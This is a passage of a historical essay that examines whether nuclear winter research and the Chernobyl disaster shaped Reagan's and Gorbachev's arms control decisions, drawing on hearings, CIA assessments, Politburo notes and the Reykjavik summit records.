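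Weinberger also admitted that the policies he listed began before anyone was investigating climatic effects. In his preface he recalled that officials had reviewed other possible global effects of nuclear war, and had concluded each time that the basic policy would be sound even if the effect was severe. On this reasoning, better climate research could change weapon designs or targets, but hardly any result could have led the department to question its main policy.

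Cohen was disappointed. He said that the department could hardly have made the evaluation he had asked for in 17 pages, and that it had not discussed how a nuclear winter might affect military operations. Keyworth, though he worked for the same president, called the report "mostly mush". The department sent Congress another report the following year, which leading senators also found inadequate.

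### Sagan and Perle

Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued over the report at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on 14 March 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would have given the report a D if a graduate student had handed it in, or a C minus if he was in a good mood. He complained that the department had used the science to justify its policies instead of reconsidering them, and had left out the effects on food, plants, animals and society.

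Perle replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement", and that he would not even give it an F. He said an effective deterrent was the best assurance against a nuclear winter. Sagan called SDI a "Maginot Line in the sky", referring to the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He proposed that American and Soviet scientists study the problem together, but Perle objected that Soviet scientists let politics distort their findings.

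Behind the insults, Sagan and Perle disagreed about how to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Sagan wanted to limit the damage a war could do, because he assumed that deterrence might fail one day. Perle wanted to keep war unlikely, and he thought that the worse a war would be, the more important it was to deter one. But his argument doesn't show that the United States needed more than 20,000 warheads for deterrence. If a few hundred could deter the Soviet Union just as well, the smaller arsenals Sagan wanted would have limited the damage without making war more likely. Their main disagreement was over how many weapons it takes to prevent a war, and nuclear winter research couldn't resolve it because it dealt only with a war's consequences.

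Timothy Wirth, a Democratic congressman, had already given the simplest version of Sagan's argument on NBC when he said that nuclear winter implied building fewer weapons, not more.

### Whether any decision followed

No National Security Council paper, change to the war plan, or START position is known to give nuclear winter as a reason. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects Of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide to its records, lists folders on the subject in Keyworth's files, in those of the council's European and Soviet staff, and in those of Ronald Lehman, who worked on arms control at the council. The folders' existence shows only that staff were following the subject. Those folders, or the secret records on war planning, could still contain a paper that gives nuclear winter as a reason for a decision.

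The public records do show continuity. The START and INF proposals that Weinberger described to Congress in 1985 were essentially those Reagan had made before anyone had calculated a nuclear winter. Burr finds that the Pentagon did not seriously begin reducing the number and destructiveness of the weapons in its war plans until the late 1980s, and he does not attribute that effort to climate research.

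The planners also continued to leave fire out of their calculations. Harold Brode, a physicist whose earlier work the TTAPS team had used, developed a way to predict fire damage from nuclear weapons. By the late 1980s it was ready for use in target planning. Military officials turned it down, partly because of the cost, but mainly because they could already achieve the damage they needed by counting blast alone. Because the smoke would come from fires, planners who did not count them could not have known how much their own war plan might cool the climate.

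Civil defence changed little either. In 1985 outside analysts sent the Pentagon an unofficial report that raised questions about whether existing civil defence plans would work in a nuclear winter, and how such a winter would affect strategy and the choice of targets. A spokesman for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for civil defence, acknowledged that the agency had not looked into the long-range implications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

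In March 1988 a government committee set up by the White House reviewed SCOPE's volume on food and farming at the request of the Department of Agriculture. Its experts modeled maize and soybean growth and found a high chance that crops would fail completely as far south as the latitude of North Carolina if temperatures fell by 15°C for even one month of the growing season. They concluded that SCOPE's worst case might be a "gross underestimation" of the effects on people. This was one of the strongest official acknowledgments of the danger, but it came three months after Reagan had signed the INF Treaty and attracted almost no attention.

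Historians disagree about how much nuclear winter mattered. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), concludes that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy. He had argued earlier that the Reagan administration co-opted it to promote deterrence and SDI. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have too readily dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement and that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons. He thinks Sagan spent too much effort on scientists and the government and too little on the public, though Knoblauch thinks this underrates Sagan's publicity campaign.

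Badash and Rubinson can both be right about the United States, because Badash mainly describes decisions and Rubinson a debate. Sagan and his colleagues got Congress to demand a report, and they made the Defense Department explain in public why a possible climatic catastrophe was no reason to change course. Reagan took the danger seriously enough to mention it without being asked. But he and Weinberger used it to defend programmes they had chosen before they heard of it, and as far as the available records show, neither gave up a weapon or altered an offer to Moscow because of it.

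## Soviet scientists, Gorbachev and nuclear winter

In March 1985, three days after Gorbachev became Soviet leader, Perle told Congress that Soviet scientists let politics distort their findings. American intelligence analysts had reached much the same view of the Soviet work on nuclear winter three months earlier. In 2000 Gorbachev said that the calculations of Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act against nuclear weapons. If Perle and Gorbachev were both right, a finding that Soviet officials promoted abroad as propaganda also influenced their own leader.

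### The model of Aleksandrov and Stenchikov

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov worked at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Aleksandrov, a mathematician, studied gases and plasmas until his superiors moved him to climate research in 1976. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment released in 2010, he visited the United States in 1978, 1980 and 1982 under a scientific exchange agreement, used a Cray supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and obtained two versions of an American climate model.

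Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defence who worked under contract to the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, described the Soviet version of the model in a technical report, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986). The Soviet version was based on a 1971 American model that was already rather obsolete. It divided the atmosphere into two layers, reaching a height of about 12 kilometres, with about 360 boxes in each. Each box measured 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, so one at the latitude of Paris had more than twice the area of France. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov coupled this to a simple model of the upper ocean. Simulating one year took about 40 hours on their own computer, compared with about eight minutes on a Cray.

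The Soviet scientists Aleksandrov and Stenchikov presented their simulation of a nuclear winter at a conference in Sicily in August 1983, four months after the TTAPS scientists had shown their own results to colleagues in Massachusetts. The Soviet simulation was crude, but it was the first in three dimensions, and it allowed the sea to cool over the simulated year. In their 1984 simulation, winds also carried the smoke, which spread into the southern hemisphere.

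The Soviet scientists took their figures for the war's smoke and fires from Western work by Crutzen and Birks and by the TTAPS team, and chose severe ones. They assumed a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the TTAPS baseline, and a million square kilometres of burning forest, also twice the TTAPS figure. Aleksandrov explained that 10,000 megatons had been the basic case in an early TTAPS draft.

They also made a serious mistake. The TTAPS team had given a single figure for the sunlight that smoke and dust absorb and scatter, but Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated it all as absorption, so dust in their model blocked sunlight as thoroughly as soot. Michael MacCracken, a Livermore climate scientist, estimated that the error was equivalent to putting about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke into the air instead of 225 million. CIA analysts estimated the equivalent at about 700 million.

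Western scientists pointed this out repeatedly. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, reduced the optical depth of the smoke from 7 to 2.2. By the formula given earlier, that raises the share of direct sunlight that gets through from 0.09 per cent to 11 per cent. They published the milder results in English, but other Soviet writers on nuclear winter ignored them and kept citing the 1983 results.

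### Whether the Soviet work confirmed the American work

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation" of the danger, and Soviet spokesmen also claimed independent confirmation. But the prediction of a nuclear winter depends mainly on how much smoke a war would produce and what that smoke would do to the climate. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov borrowed their smoke estimate, so they could not confirm it. They did test the effect on the climate, which was worth doing because many critics thought that winds and oceans would remove most of the cooling. However, their absorption error exaggerated the cooling and made the test much less useful than it looked in 1983.

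At the Washington conference that autumn, Sagan had asked the Soviet scientists for independent data: measurements of dust from Soviet nuclear tests before 1963, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires, and the kinds of war that Soviet experts thought likely. They supplied none of it. In September 1984, even Turco, the lead author of the TTAPS paper, complained that the Soviet side had produced no substantial physical data and little sign of objective analysis.

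Soviet scientists' public claims went much further than their model. Aleksandrov told a Soviet news agency in April 1984 that a nuclear war of any size would mean either the end of the human race or its decline to a level "lower than prehistoric". That August Nikita Moiseyev, the deputy director of the Computing Centre, wrote that 100 to 150 megatons would end life on Earth. The TTAPS team had calculated that a 100-megaton war would freeze the land for months, a much less severe result than the end of all life.

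Some Soviet scientists objected to such claims. Mikhail Budyko, a leading climatologist, warned that small differences in a model's assumptions could greatly change its results. Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, thought Aleksandrov's group had claimed far more than its limited work justified.

### Aleksandrov's disappearance

Aleksandrov got on well with the Americans he met. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), he liked hamburgers, held an Oregon driving licence, stayed at MacCracken's home and read Pushkin to his son's class. A newspaper reported a "secret talk" after one brunch with local clergy at MacCracken's house. When MacCracken visited Moscow three months later, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, who wanted to hear about the brunch.

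On 31 March 1985 Aleksandrov gave a talk on nuclear winter at a disarmament meeting in Córdoba, Spain. He then returned to the Soviet embassy in Madrid and vanished, leaving a wife and daughter. MacCracken calls it a cold case. Andrew Revkin, a journalist who profiled Aleksandrov in 1986, believes he is almost certainly dead, but nobody has established what happened to him or why.

Gorbachev had been in power for only 20 days when Aleksandrov disappeared, so if Gorbachev learned about Aleksandrov's work as leader, someone else must have explained it to him.

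### The American intelligence assessments

The CIA assessment of December 1984 also represented the views of the intelligence branches of the Defense and Energy departments. It drew mainly on scientists, diplomats, the foreign press and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The assessment took no position on whether nuclear winter was real, but it described the Soviet research as "not convincing" and almost entirely dependent on American ideas, data and models.

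They described a well-organised campaign aimed chiefly at Western scientists, who might then influence their own governments. By the autumn of 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners mentioned nuclear winter about once a week. Visitors to some international conferences found that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report, including a passage on nuclear winter. Aleksandrov testified to a congressional subcommittee. Some Soviet scientists privately admitted to Western colleagues that their work contained errors, but kept presenting the severe results as certain. Soviet media at home portrayed the country as leading a crusade for disarmament, without discussing Moscow's opposition to deep cuts in long-range weapons.

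Gouré reached similar conclusions from published sources in an earlier report, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985). He saw no sign that the hypothesis had influenced Soviet weapons programmes or the steady improvement of Soviet civil defence.

Both assessments came from people whose employers had an interest in the answer. The Defense Nuclear Agency was part of the Defense Department, which was telling Congress that nuclear winter required no change of policy, and the department's case was stronger if the Soviets did not take the theory seriously either. The technical criticism still holds up, because Stenchikov himself corrected the main error. The judgement about motives is harder to check. The analysts noted in a footnote that a few Western scientists disagreed and considered the Soviet research original, independent and useful. That view is generous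 to the 1983 model, but the charge of pure propaganda does not fit Stenchikov well either, since he published a correction that made the result less frightening.

### How propaganda can also be believed

Officials can spread a claim as propaganda and still believe it, and the claim may be true. Soviet officials had good reason to publicise nuclear winter whether they thought it certain, possible or nonsense, so the publicity doesn't show what they believed. The CIA's analysts recognised this and wrote that the leaders' private views were unknown. They guessed that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions but not to end life on Earth. Reagan, too, had taken the theory seriously and made use of it.

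A campaign can also persuade the people who run it. A Soviet leader might have heard about nuclear winter from his own Academy of Sciences, read about it in the Soviet press, and then learned that famous Americans agreed. These would have seemed like three independent sources, but they all relied on the same few estimates of smoke.

The theory was convenient abroad but caused difficulties at home. In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, then head of the Soviet government, warned that a nuclear war would destroy world civilisation. Within weeks, colleagues led by Nikita Khrushchev forced him to say that only capitalism would perish. Thirty years later, American analysts still thought that Soviet war plans relied on massive strikes, if possible before the enemy fired. If nuclear winter was real, such a strike would be suicidal even if the United States did not fire back. The analysts therefore expected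 Soviet officials to demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet.

They also suggested that a large increase in food reserves would be an early sign that Soviet leaders took nuclear winter seriously. Soviet civil defence planned for people to survive on stored food for about 30 days, until the worst fallout had decayed, but a nuclear winter would require about a year's supply. Food reserves are better evidence of belief than speeches because they cost money. Neither the CIA nor Gouré reported such an increase, though both were writing about the years before Gorbachev had much chance to change anything.

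### Velikhov, Sagdeev and access to Gorbachev

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, is the most likely link between the models and Gorbachev. He probably assigned Aleksandrov to study nuclear winter. From May 1983 Velikhov chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against Nuclear War, which the CIA regarded as part of the propaganda effort.

Velikhov said that he had personally briefed foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and chief of the general staff Nikolai Ogarkov on nuclear winter. This is his own account, and he had an interest in seeming influential. He did not name Gorbachev, who was already in the Politburo. By the time Gorbachev was making his main decisions on nuclear weapons, all three men had left those posts. Ogarkov had lost his by December 1984, Ustinov died that month, and Gromyko left the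 foreign ministry in July 1985.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, worked with Velikhov and with Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute. In the interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), he recalls that the Americans had hoped the two men were influential but did not know if they were. After Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the Americans learned that both were advising him.

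Von Hippel saw how Velikhov used his access to Gorbachev. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to Gorbachev's moratorium on tests. Hardliners in the Politburo objected strongly, and Gorbachev afterwards suggested dropping the idea. Velikhov told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov may have embellished the story, but the seismologists were there and the monitoring went ahead.

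Von Hippel also spoke to Gorbachev at meetings that Velikhov organised. In July 1986 von Hippel explained how to detect a small nuclear test hidden in an earthquake. In February 1987 he argued that missile defence was futile and proposed cutting nuclear stockpiles by 90 per cent. By his account, neither talk was about nuclear winter.

Shortly before the February meeting, the KGB secretly recorded von Hippel and a colleague talking to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in his Moscow flat, and sent Gorbachev a transcript. Somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages in it, mostly facts about the balance of forces. The underlining suggests that he was collecting material for arguments about weapons. It doesn't show what he thought of nuclear winter, because the conversation was about SDI and warhead numbers.

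This evidence shows that Velikhov could have told Gorbachev about nuclear winter at almost any time after March 1985, and that Gorbachev listened to him on other subjects. Velikhov's argument against nuclear weapons in 1986 went beyond their effects on the climate. In WGBH's *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), recorded for an American television series, he called the weapons suicidal "in any form or quantity", citing his talks with American colleagues and his work on the Chernobyl accident.

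### The plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that the world abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, in three stages:

1. Over five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory, keeping no more than 6,000 warheads each. They would also remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe.
2. From 1990 the other nuclear powers would join in, and everyone would eliminate short-range nuclear weapons.
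3. From 1995 they would dismantle whatever remained, finishing by the end of 1999.

The first stage depended on both sides giving up space weapons, which meant SDI.

The details of Gorbachev's plan suggest that it was not mainly a response to nuclear winter, though it looks like one. After the first stage the two sides would still have had 12,000 long-range warheads between them, more than the 10,400 that explode in the TTAPS baseline war. Someone worried mainly about the climate would have wanted to get below the dangerous level quickly, as Sagan did, or at least to protect cities. Gorbachev's stages followed the usual arms control categories and gave priority to the weapons that most worried Soviet generals.

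Those generals helped develop the plan. Marshal Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor as chief of the general staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko wrote in a memoir published in 1992 that the plan grew out of a draft the general staff prepared in 1985. Some of its drafters probably expected the West to refuse, which would have given the Soviet Union a propaganda success without having to disarm. But Gorbachev's willingness at Reykjavik that October to discuss eliminating nuclear weapons suggests that he meant it.

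A Soviet spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, gave a vaguer explanation of the change in policy. When asked in WGBH's *Interview with Gennady Gerasimov, 1987* (1987) why Moscow had rejected the zero option in 1981 and later moved towards it, he replied, "In time we became wiser, and also the Americans became wiser", and cited the January plan.

In December 1984 the CIA did not expect Soviet policy to change "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research", and it expected Moscow to go on opposing deep cuts in its largest missiles. Thirteen months later Gorbachev offered to scrap them all. The CIA was badly wrong about Soviet policy, but it may have been right about the influence of nuclear winter research, because other things could have changed Gorbachev's mind.

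### What Gorbachev said in power

On 16 February 1987 Gorbachev addressed an international forum in Moscow that grew out of Velikhov's idea of inviting scientists to discuss the January plan. The Soviet mission circulated the text at the United Nations as *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee* (1987). Gorbachev said that nuclear weapons had given humanity the means to end its own existence, and that the human race had "lost its immortality" and could regain it only by destroying the weapons. He also said that one missile submarine carried the destructive power of several Second World Wars.

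His argument against deterrence was more about the risk of accidents than the consequences of nuclear war. He thought that as nuclear weapons multiplied and became more complicated, technical faults, human weakness and malice were more likely to cause a disaster. He cited Chernobyl as a warning of what happens when people interfere with nature without thinking ahead.

Gorbachev did not mention nuclear winter. He spoke of a nuclear "deluge", "whirlwind" and "storm", and listed "ecological catastrophe" as a separate danger from nuclear death. The occasion suited the subject, since scientists in the hall knew the research and the world press was sympathetic. He may have left it out because Thompson and Schneider had published their milder estimate the previous summer, because extinction was a simpler idea, or because he wasn't thinking much about the climate. The speech doesn't show which. He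 did openly give a different motive, saying that Soviet foreign policy depended more than ever on domestic policy and the need to concentrate on improving the country.

In his book *Perestroika*, published later in 1987, Gorbachev wrote that a basic principle of his new thinking was that nuclear war could not serve any political, economic or ideological goal. At the United Nations in December 1988, in a speech reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, he said that nuclear weapons had revealed "the absolute limits" of military force and that humankind faced a problem of survival. These statements are consistent with a belief in nuclear winter, but blast, fire and fallout alone could have justified them.

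Gorbachev's aides, above all Anatoly Chernyaev, kept notes of what he said in the Politburo. A passage in which he gave the climate calculations as a reason for a proposal, before or while he made it, would be far better evidence than any interview from his retirement. Without such a passage, the record of his years in power shows that he often spoke of human extinction but did not visibly connect it with nuclear winter.

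### What Gorbachev said afterwards

In August 1994, after he had left office, Gorbachev told the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov about receiving the Soviet nuclear codes in March 1985. He said he felt no drama at the time because he already knew how much power the two sides had accumulated, and added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" He did not say which report he meant. The historian Zubok quotes the interview in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*.

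If Gorbachev remembered correctly, he learned of nuclear winter before he took power, when Velikhov was briefing ministers. That is quite believable. But in the same answer he said that a thousandth of the accumulated power would destroy all life on Earth. SCOPE estimated that the two arsenals held about 12,000 megatons, so a thousandth would be about 12 megatons. The smallest war that the TTAPS team simulated was eight times larger, and even Moiseyev, in his most dramatic article, put the threshold at 100 megatons or more. Gorbachev cannot have taken his figure from the models. He seems to have picked up the general message that very few weapons would be fatal and attached a round number to it.

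Gorbachev's most quoted statement on nuclear winter comes from Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), an interview he gave in New York that September. The interviewer recalled his warnings about nuclear weapons and asked whether equally daring steps could now save the environment. Gorbachev answered that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth", and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality".

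Gorbachev's words are genuine, but people often read too much into them. He spoke of a stimulus to "us", not to himself specifically. A stimulus can be one influence among several, and he did not name a decision that followed from it. He was also speaking 14 years after the January plan.

Gorbachev also had reasons to put it that way. In 2000 he was leading Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, and trying to persuade governments to act on scientists' warnings. Saying that he had acted on their warnings about nuclear war gave him a good precedent, and the question practically invited that answer. The answer also made him look better than the common Western argument that Reagan's military build-up had forced the Soviet Union to change, because it showed him acting from knowledge and conscience rather than from a lack of money. The political scientist Janice Stein mentioned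 that argument, which she thought mistaken, in a discussion with him that Peace Magazine published as *Our common home*.

None of this means that Gorbachev invented the claim. He also mentioned nuclear winter in 1994, when he was talking about the nuclear codes rather than the environment. Both interviews indicate that he knew of the research, but only in the second did he say that it influenced him.

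Gorbachev gave other interviewers other reasons. In Lifflander's *Q&A* (2012), published in the *Moscow Times* for the 25th anniversary of the INF Treaty, he said that the Pershing II missiles, five minutes' flight from Moscow, had been "like holding a gun to our head". He told *Der Spiegel* (2015) that relations with the West would have remained at a dead end without nuclear disarmament, and agreed that the cost of the arms race had played a part. He also brought up Chernobyl. These answers don't rule out the influence of nuclear winter, but a historian relying on only one of them would get a very different idea of what had mattered most.

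Gorbachev therefore claimed more in his later statements than his earlier ones support. Most likely, he heard of nuclear winter by about 1985, found that it fitted what he already thought about nuclear war, and gave it a larger place in his account once he was campaigning for the environment. In a Retro Report documentary, von Hippel says that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. That is accurate, but "testified" refers to what Gorbachev said years later.

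### The Future of Life Award

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave its annual award to eight people for their work on nuclear winter, including Crutzen, Birks, Sagan, Turco, Toon, Robock and Stenchikov. *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), an announcement by KAUST, the Saudi university where he then taught, is based on a video about the research. It says the agreement between American and Soviet scientists "paved the way to help persuade both Gorbachev and Reagan" that a nuclear war can never be won and must never be fought.

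For Reagan this is wrong, because his radio address of April 1982 came well over a year before Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had a result.

The case that nuclear winter research influenced Gorbachev is stronger than the case for Reagan, but still weak. Gorbachev had probably heard of nuclear winter by November 1985, when he and Reagan jointly stated in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." But by the CIA's account, Soviet leaders had been saying in public for more than twenty years that a nuclear war would be an unprecedented disaster, so he could have agreed to that sentence without the research. His interview in 2000 supports the weaker claim that the research gave him another reason to act.

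The scientists may have had more influence through their contacts with Americans than through their climate calculations. Velikhov's committee received visitors from von Hippel's federation in Tbilisi in November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's conference in Washington, and the two groups met again in Washington the following May. When Gorbachev came to power, Velikhov already knew Americans who could advise on how to verify a test ban, and he could bring them to the Kremlin. Von Hippel's account of the seismologists in Kazakhstan documents a change in what the Soviet government allowed, and no one has yet documented a comparable effect of nuclear winter research.

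## Chernobyl and the Soviet concessions of 1986 and 1987

Early on 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted over much of Europe. Gorbachev had been in power for thirteen months. Over the next twenty months he dropped one Soviet condition after another in the arms talks and then signed the INF Treaty. In retirement he said that the accident had opened his eyes. The case that Chernobyl influenced a leader is stronger than the case for any film or calculation, because Gorbachev had to manage a real disaster for months. But he had made several of his boldest offers before it happened.

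### What the Politburo faced

The Politburo, the party leaders who governed the Soviet Union, discussed the explosion two days later. Vladimir Dolgikh, who oversaw energy for the party, reported that the station's staff had been following regulations, that one person had died and that another was missing. He gave the radiation near the reactor as 1,000 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo April 28 1986* (1986). If he meant roentgens per hour, the usual measure, an hour there would have been fatal. The authorities had already evacuated the nearest town but told the public nothing until that evening, after Swedish monitoring stations detected the fallout.

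Dolgikh was wrong about the regulations. On 3 July a government commission told the Politburo that operators running a test had switched off the emergency cooling and blocked an automatic shutdown. The reactor's design then made the accident far worse. The station had had 104 emergency shutdowns in the previous five years. Soviet civil defence existed to protect the population in a nuclear war. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the commission's spokesman admitted that civil defence and the health services had been unprepared for the accident, and that there were no precise rules for evacuating people.

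In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), a furious Gorbachev complains that there had not been enough radiation meters, that people had celebrated weddings nearby, and that children had played outdoors. Ukraine's party leader asked what to do about 600,000 children from Kiev, whom the authorities had sent away for the summer and would have to bring back. Gorbachev told the scientists and ministers that they had expected the Politburo to look up to them as if they were "gods".

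Gorbachev mainly criticized the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had designed the reactor. The same ministry made the Soviet Union's nuclear warheads, so the accident gave him a reason to distrust some of the people who advised him on weapons. This may have been one of the accident's more important effects on arms policy, though the notes of 3 July do not show him making the connection.

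Gorbachev also demanded openness, except on anything "specifically" military, but he did not keep to this even on civilian matters. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya had concluded from papers declassified after the Soviet collapse that Politburo members knew the truth about Chernobyl and chose to deceive the country and the world. The Soviet government was somewhat more open by October 1986, when a missile exploded in its tube aboard a Soviet submarine north of Bermuda. This time it contacted Washington and issued a public statement, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

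### What Gorbachev and Akhromeyev said it taught them

Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on television on 14 May 1986, eighteen days after it happened. He said it had shown what an abyss would open in a nuclear war. In the same speech he extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests and repeated an offer to meet Reagan in Europe at once. He also accused Western reporters of exaggerating the death toll to justify a military build-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. The comparison with nuclear war was politically useful to him because it moved attention from Soviet secrecy to American weapons.

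Gorbachev's private remarks to the Politburo on 3 July are better evidence that he meant it. He called the accident an extraordinary event, "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, made the same comparison and added that Soviet nuclear warheads were also poorly stored. But Chernyaev recorded no arms control proposal there. The decisions concerned reactors, ministries and punishments, and Gorbachev said that a nuclear power station was more dangerous than any military object.

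Marshal Akhromeyev, who ran the military part of the clean-up, later recalled in his 1992 memoir with Kornienko that Chernobyl had turned the nuclear danger from an abstraction into something real for the Soviet people. He was describing the public's feelings at least as much as his own, and he did not say that the accident had changed his advice. The general staff had also drafted the abolition plan before the accident.

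Gorbachev made his strongest statement about Chernobyl in an article for its twentieth anniversary in 2006. He wrote that the disaster had opened his eyes as nothing else had, because people could now imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do. He added that, according to experts, a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, held the equivalent of a hundred Chernobyls. His claim that Chernobyl opened his eyes is consistent with what he said in 1986. His claim that nothing else had affected him so much is harder to reconcile with his 2000 interview, in which he described nuclear winter research as a great stimulus. He was also using the anniversary to argue for safer reactors and to criticize the existing nuclear powers for refining their arsenals.

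### Which decisions came first

The table lists the main Soviet decisions in order.

| Date | Soviet decision | Before or after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1985 | Stops nuclear tests until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joins in | Before |
| 21 November 1985 | At the Geneva summit, agrees with the United States on the principle of cutting nuclear arms by half | Before |
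| 15 January 1986 | Proposes to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, accepts on-site inspection in principle, and extends the test moratorium by three months | Before |
| 11 April 1986 | Declares itself free to test again after an American test | Before |
| 14 May 1986 | Renews the moratorium until 6 August | After |
| July 1986 | Lets American seismologists work near its test site | After, though Velikhov suggested outside monitors in October 1985 |
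| 18 August 1986 | Extends the moratorium to 1 January 1987 | After |
| 19 September 1986 | At a European security conference in Stockholm, accepts inspection of military exercises with no right of refusal | After |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Makes its offers at Reykjavik | After |
| 26 February 1987 | Resumes nuclear tests | After |
| 28 February 1987 | Separates INF from SDI | After |
| 8 December 1987 | Signs the INF Treaty | After |

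Chernobyl explains the renewal of the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing better than it explains any other decision. On 11 April 1986 the Soviet government announced that it no longer felt bound to refrain from testing, but on 14 May, after the explosion, Gorbachev renewed the moratorium. The accident probably prompted the change, and he may also have wanted something peaceful to announce in a speech about a disaster his government had tried to hide. The effect was limited, because the Soviet Union had not tested between the two announcements, and it resumed testing nine months after the renewal.

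The case is weaker for on-site inspection. Soviet leaders had refused for decades to let foreigners inspect military sites, but Gorbachev accepted inspection in principle in January 1986, before the accident. The Soviets agreed to it in practice only afterward, when Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm in late August to announce the decision. Diplomats signed the agreement three weeks later. The accident had shown Soviet leaders how badly their own secrecy could mislead them, which may have weakened opposition to inspection, but hardliners still objected to the American seismologists that summer.

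The seismologists' project shows how slowly such a change could develop. Von Hippel and Kurokawa date the project to a conversation in Copenhagen in October 1985. The Reagan administration had been hinting that the Soviets were cheating on their test moratorium with small explosions, and Velikhov suggested inviting a credible third party to check. By May 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had agreed to do so, and it soon raised $1 million. The Chernobyl accident happened while these arrangements were already under way.

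### Reykjavik

Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 15 September 1986 asking for a quick meeting. The American government expected little from it. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) uses documents from both sides to show that a White House specialist predicted on 4 October that Gorbachev would be "coy". That same day, Gorbachev told his staff to prepare a breakthrough. He wanted long-range weapons to take priority over testing, and he said several times that the final aim was to eliminate nuclear weapons. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, warned him not to use the word "concession".

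On the first morning Gorbachev offered Reagan the following, according to the American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986):

- Long-range weapons. Each side would cut them by half, and the Soviet Union would make substantial cuts in the heavy missiles that most worried the Americans.
- INF. Both sides would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet Union would stop demanding that British and French weapons count towards the total.
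- Missile defence. For at least ten years neither side would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited such defences. Testing of space weapons would stay inside laboratories.
- Tests. The two sides would start negotiating a complete ban, and could go on testing meanwhile.
- Verification. The Soviet Union would accept whatever was needed, including on-site inspection.

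The next morning Gorbachev went further and accepted a limit of 100 medium-range warheads in Soviet Asia, with the United States allowed 100 on its own territory. By the afternoon he and Reagan were discussing the end of all long-range weapons within ten years. Reagan said it would be fine with him "if we eliminated all nuclear weapons", and Gorbachev replied that they could do that. Shultz said, "Let's do it." They failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan wrote in his diary that "the price was high but I wouldn't sell", as Klein quotes it on a history website.

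According to the American notes of the four sessions at Reykjavik, neither Reagan nor Gorbachev mentioned Chernobyl, nuclear winter or *The Day After*. Savranskaya and Blanton found the Soviet and American transcripts "remarkably congruent", so a long discussion of any of these subjects is unlikely to be missing from only one side's notes. The leaders' earlier summit, in Geneva in November 1985, took place five months before the accident. Their joint statement there does not mention the film or nuclear winter either, though it is unconfirmed whether either leader raised them in private.

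On the first afternoon at Reykjavik, according to the National Security Archive's record, Reagan called nuclear weapons "horrible missiles" whose main victims were civilians, and said that threatening to slaughter masses of people in return was not civilised. He imagined a madman such as Hitler or the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi acquiring them. He used these fears to argue for SDI, as he had used nuclear winter the year before, and compared SDI to gas masks so often that Gorbachev complained.

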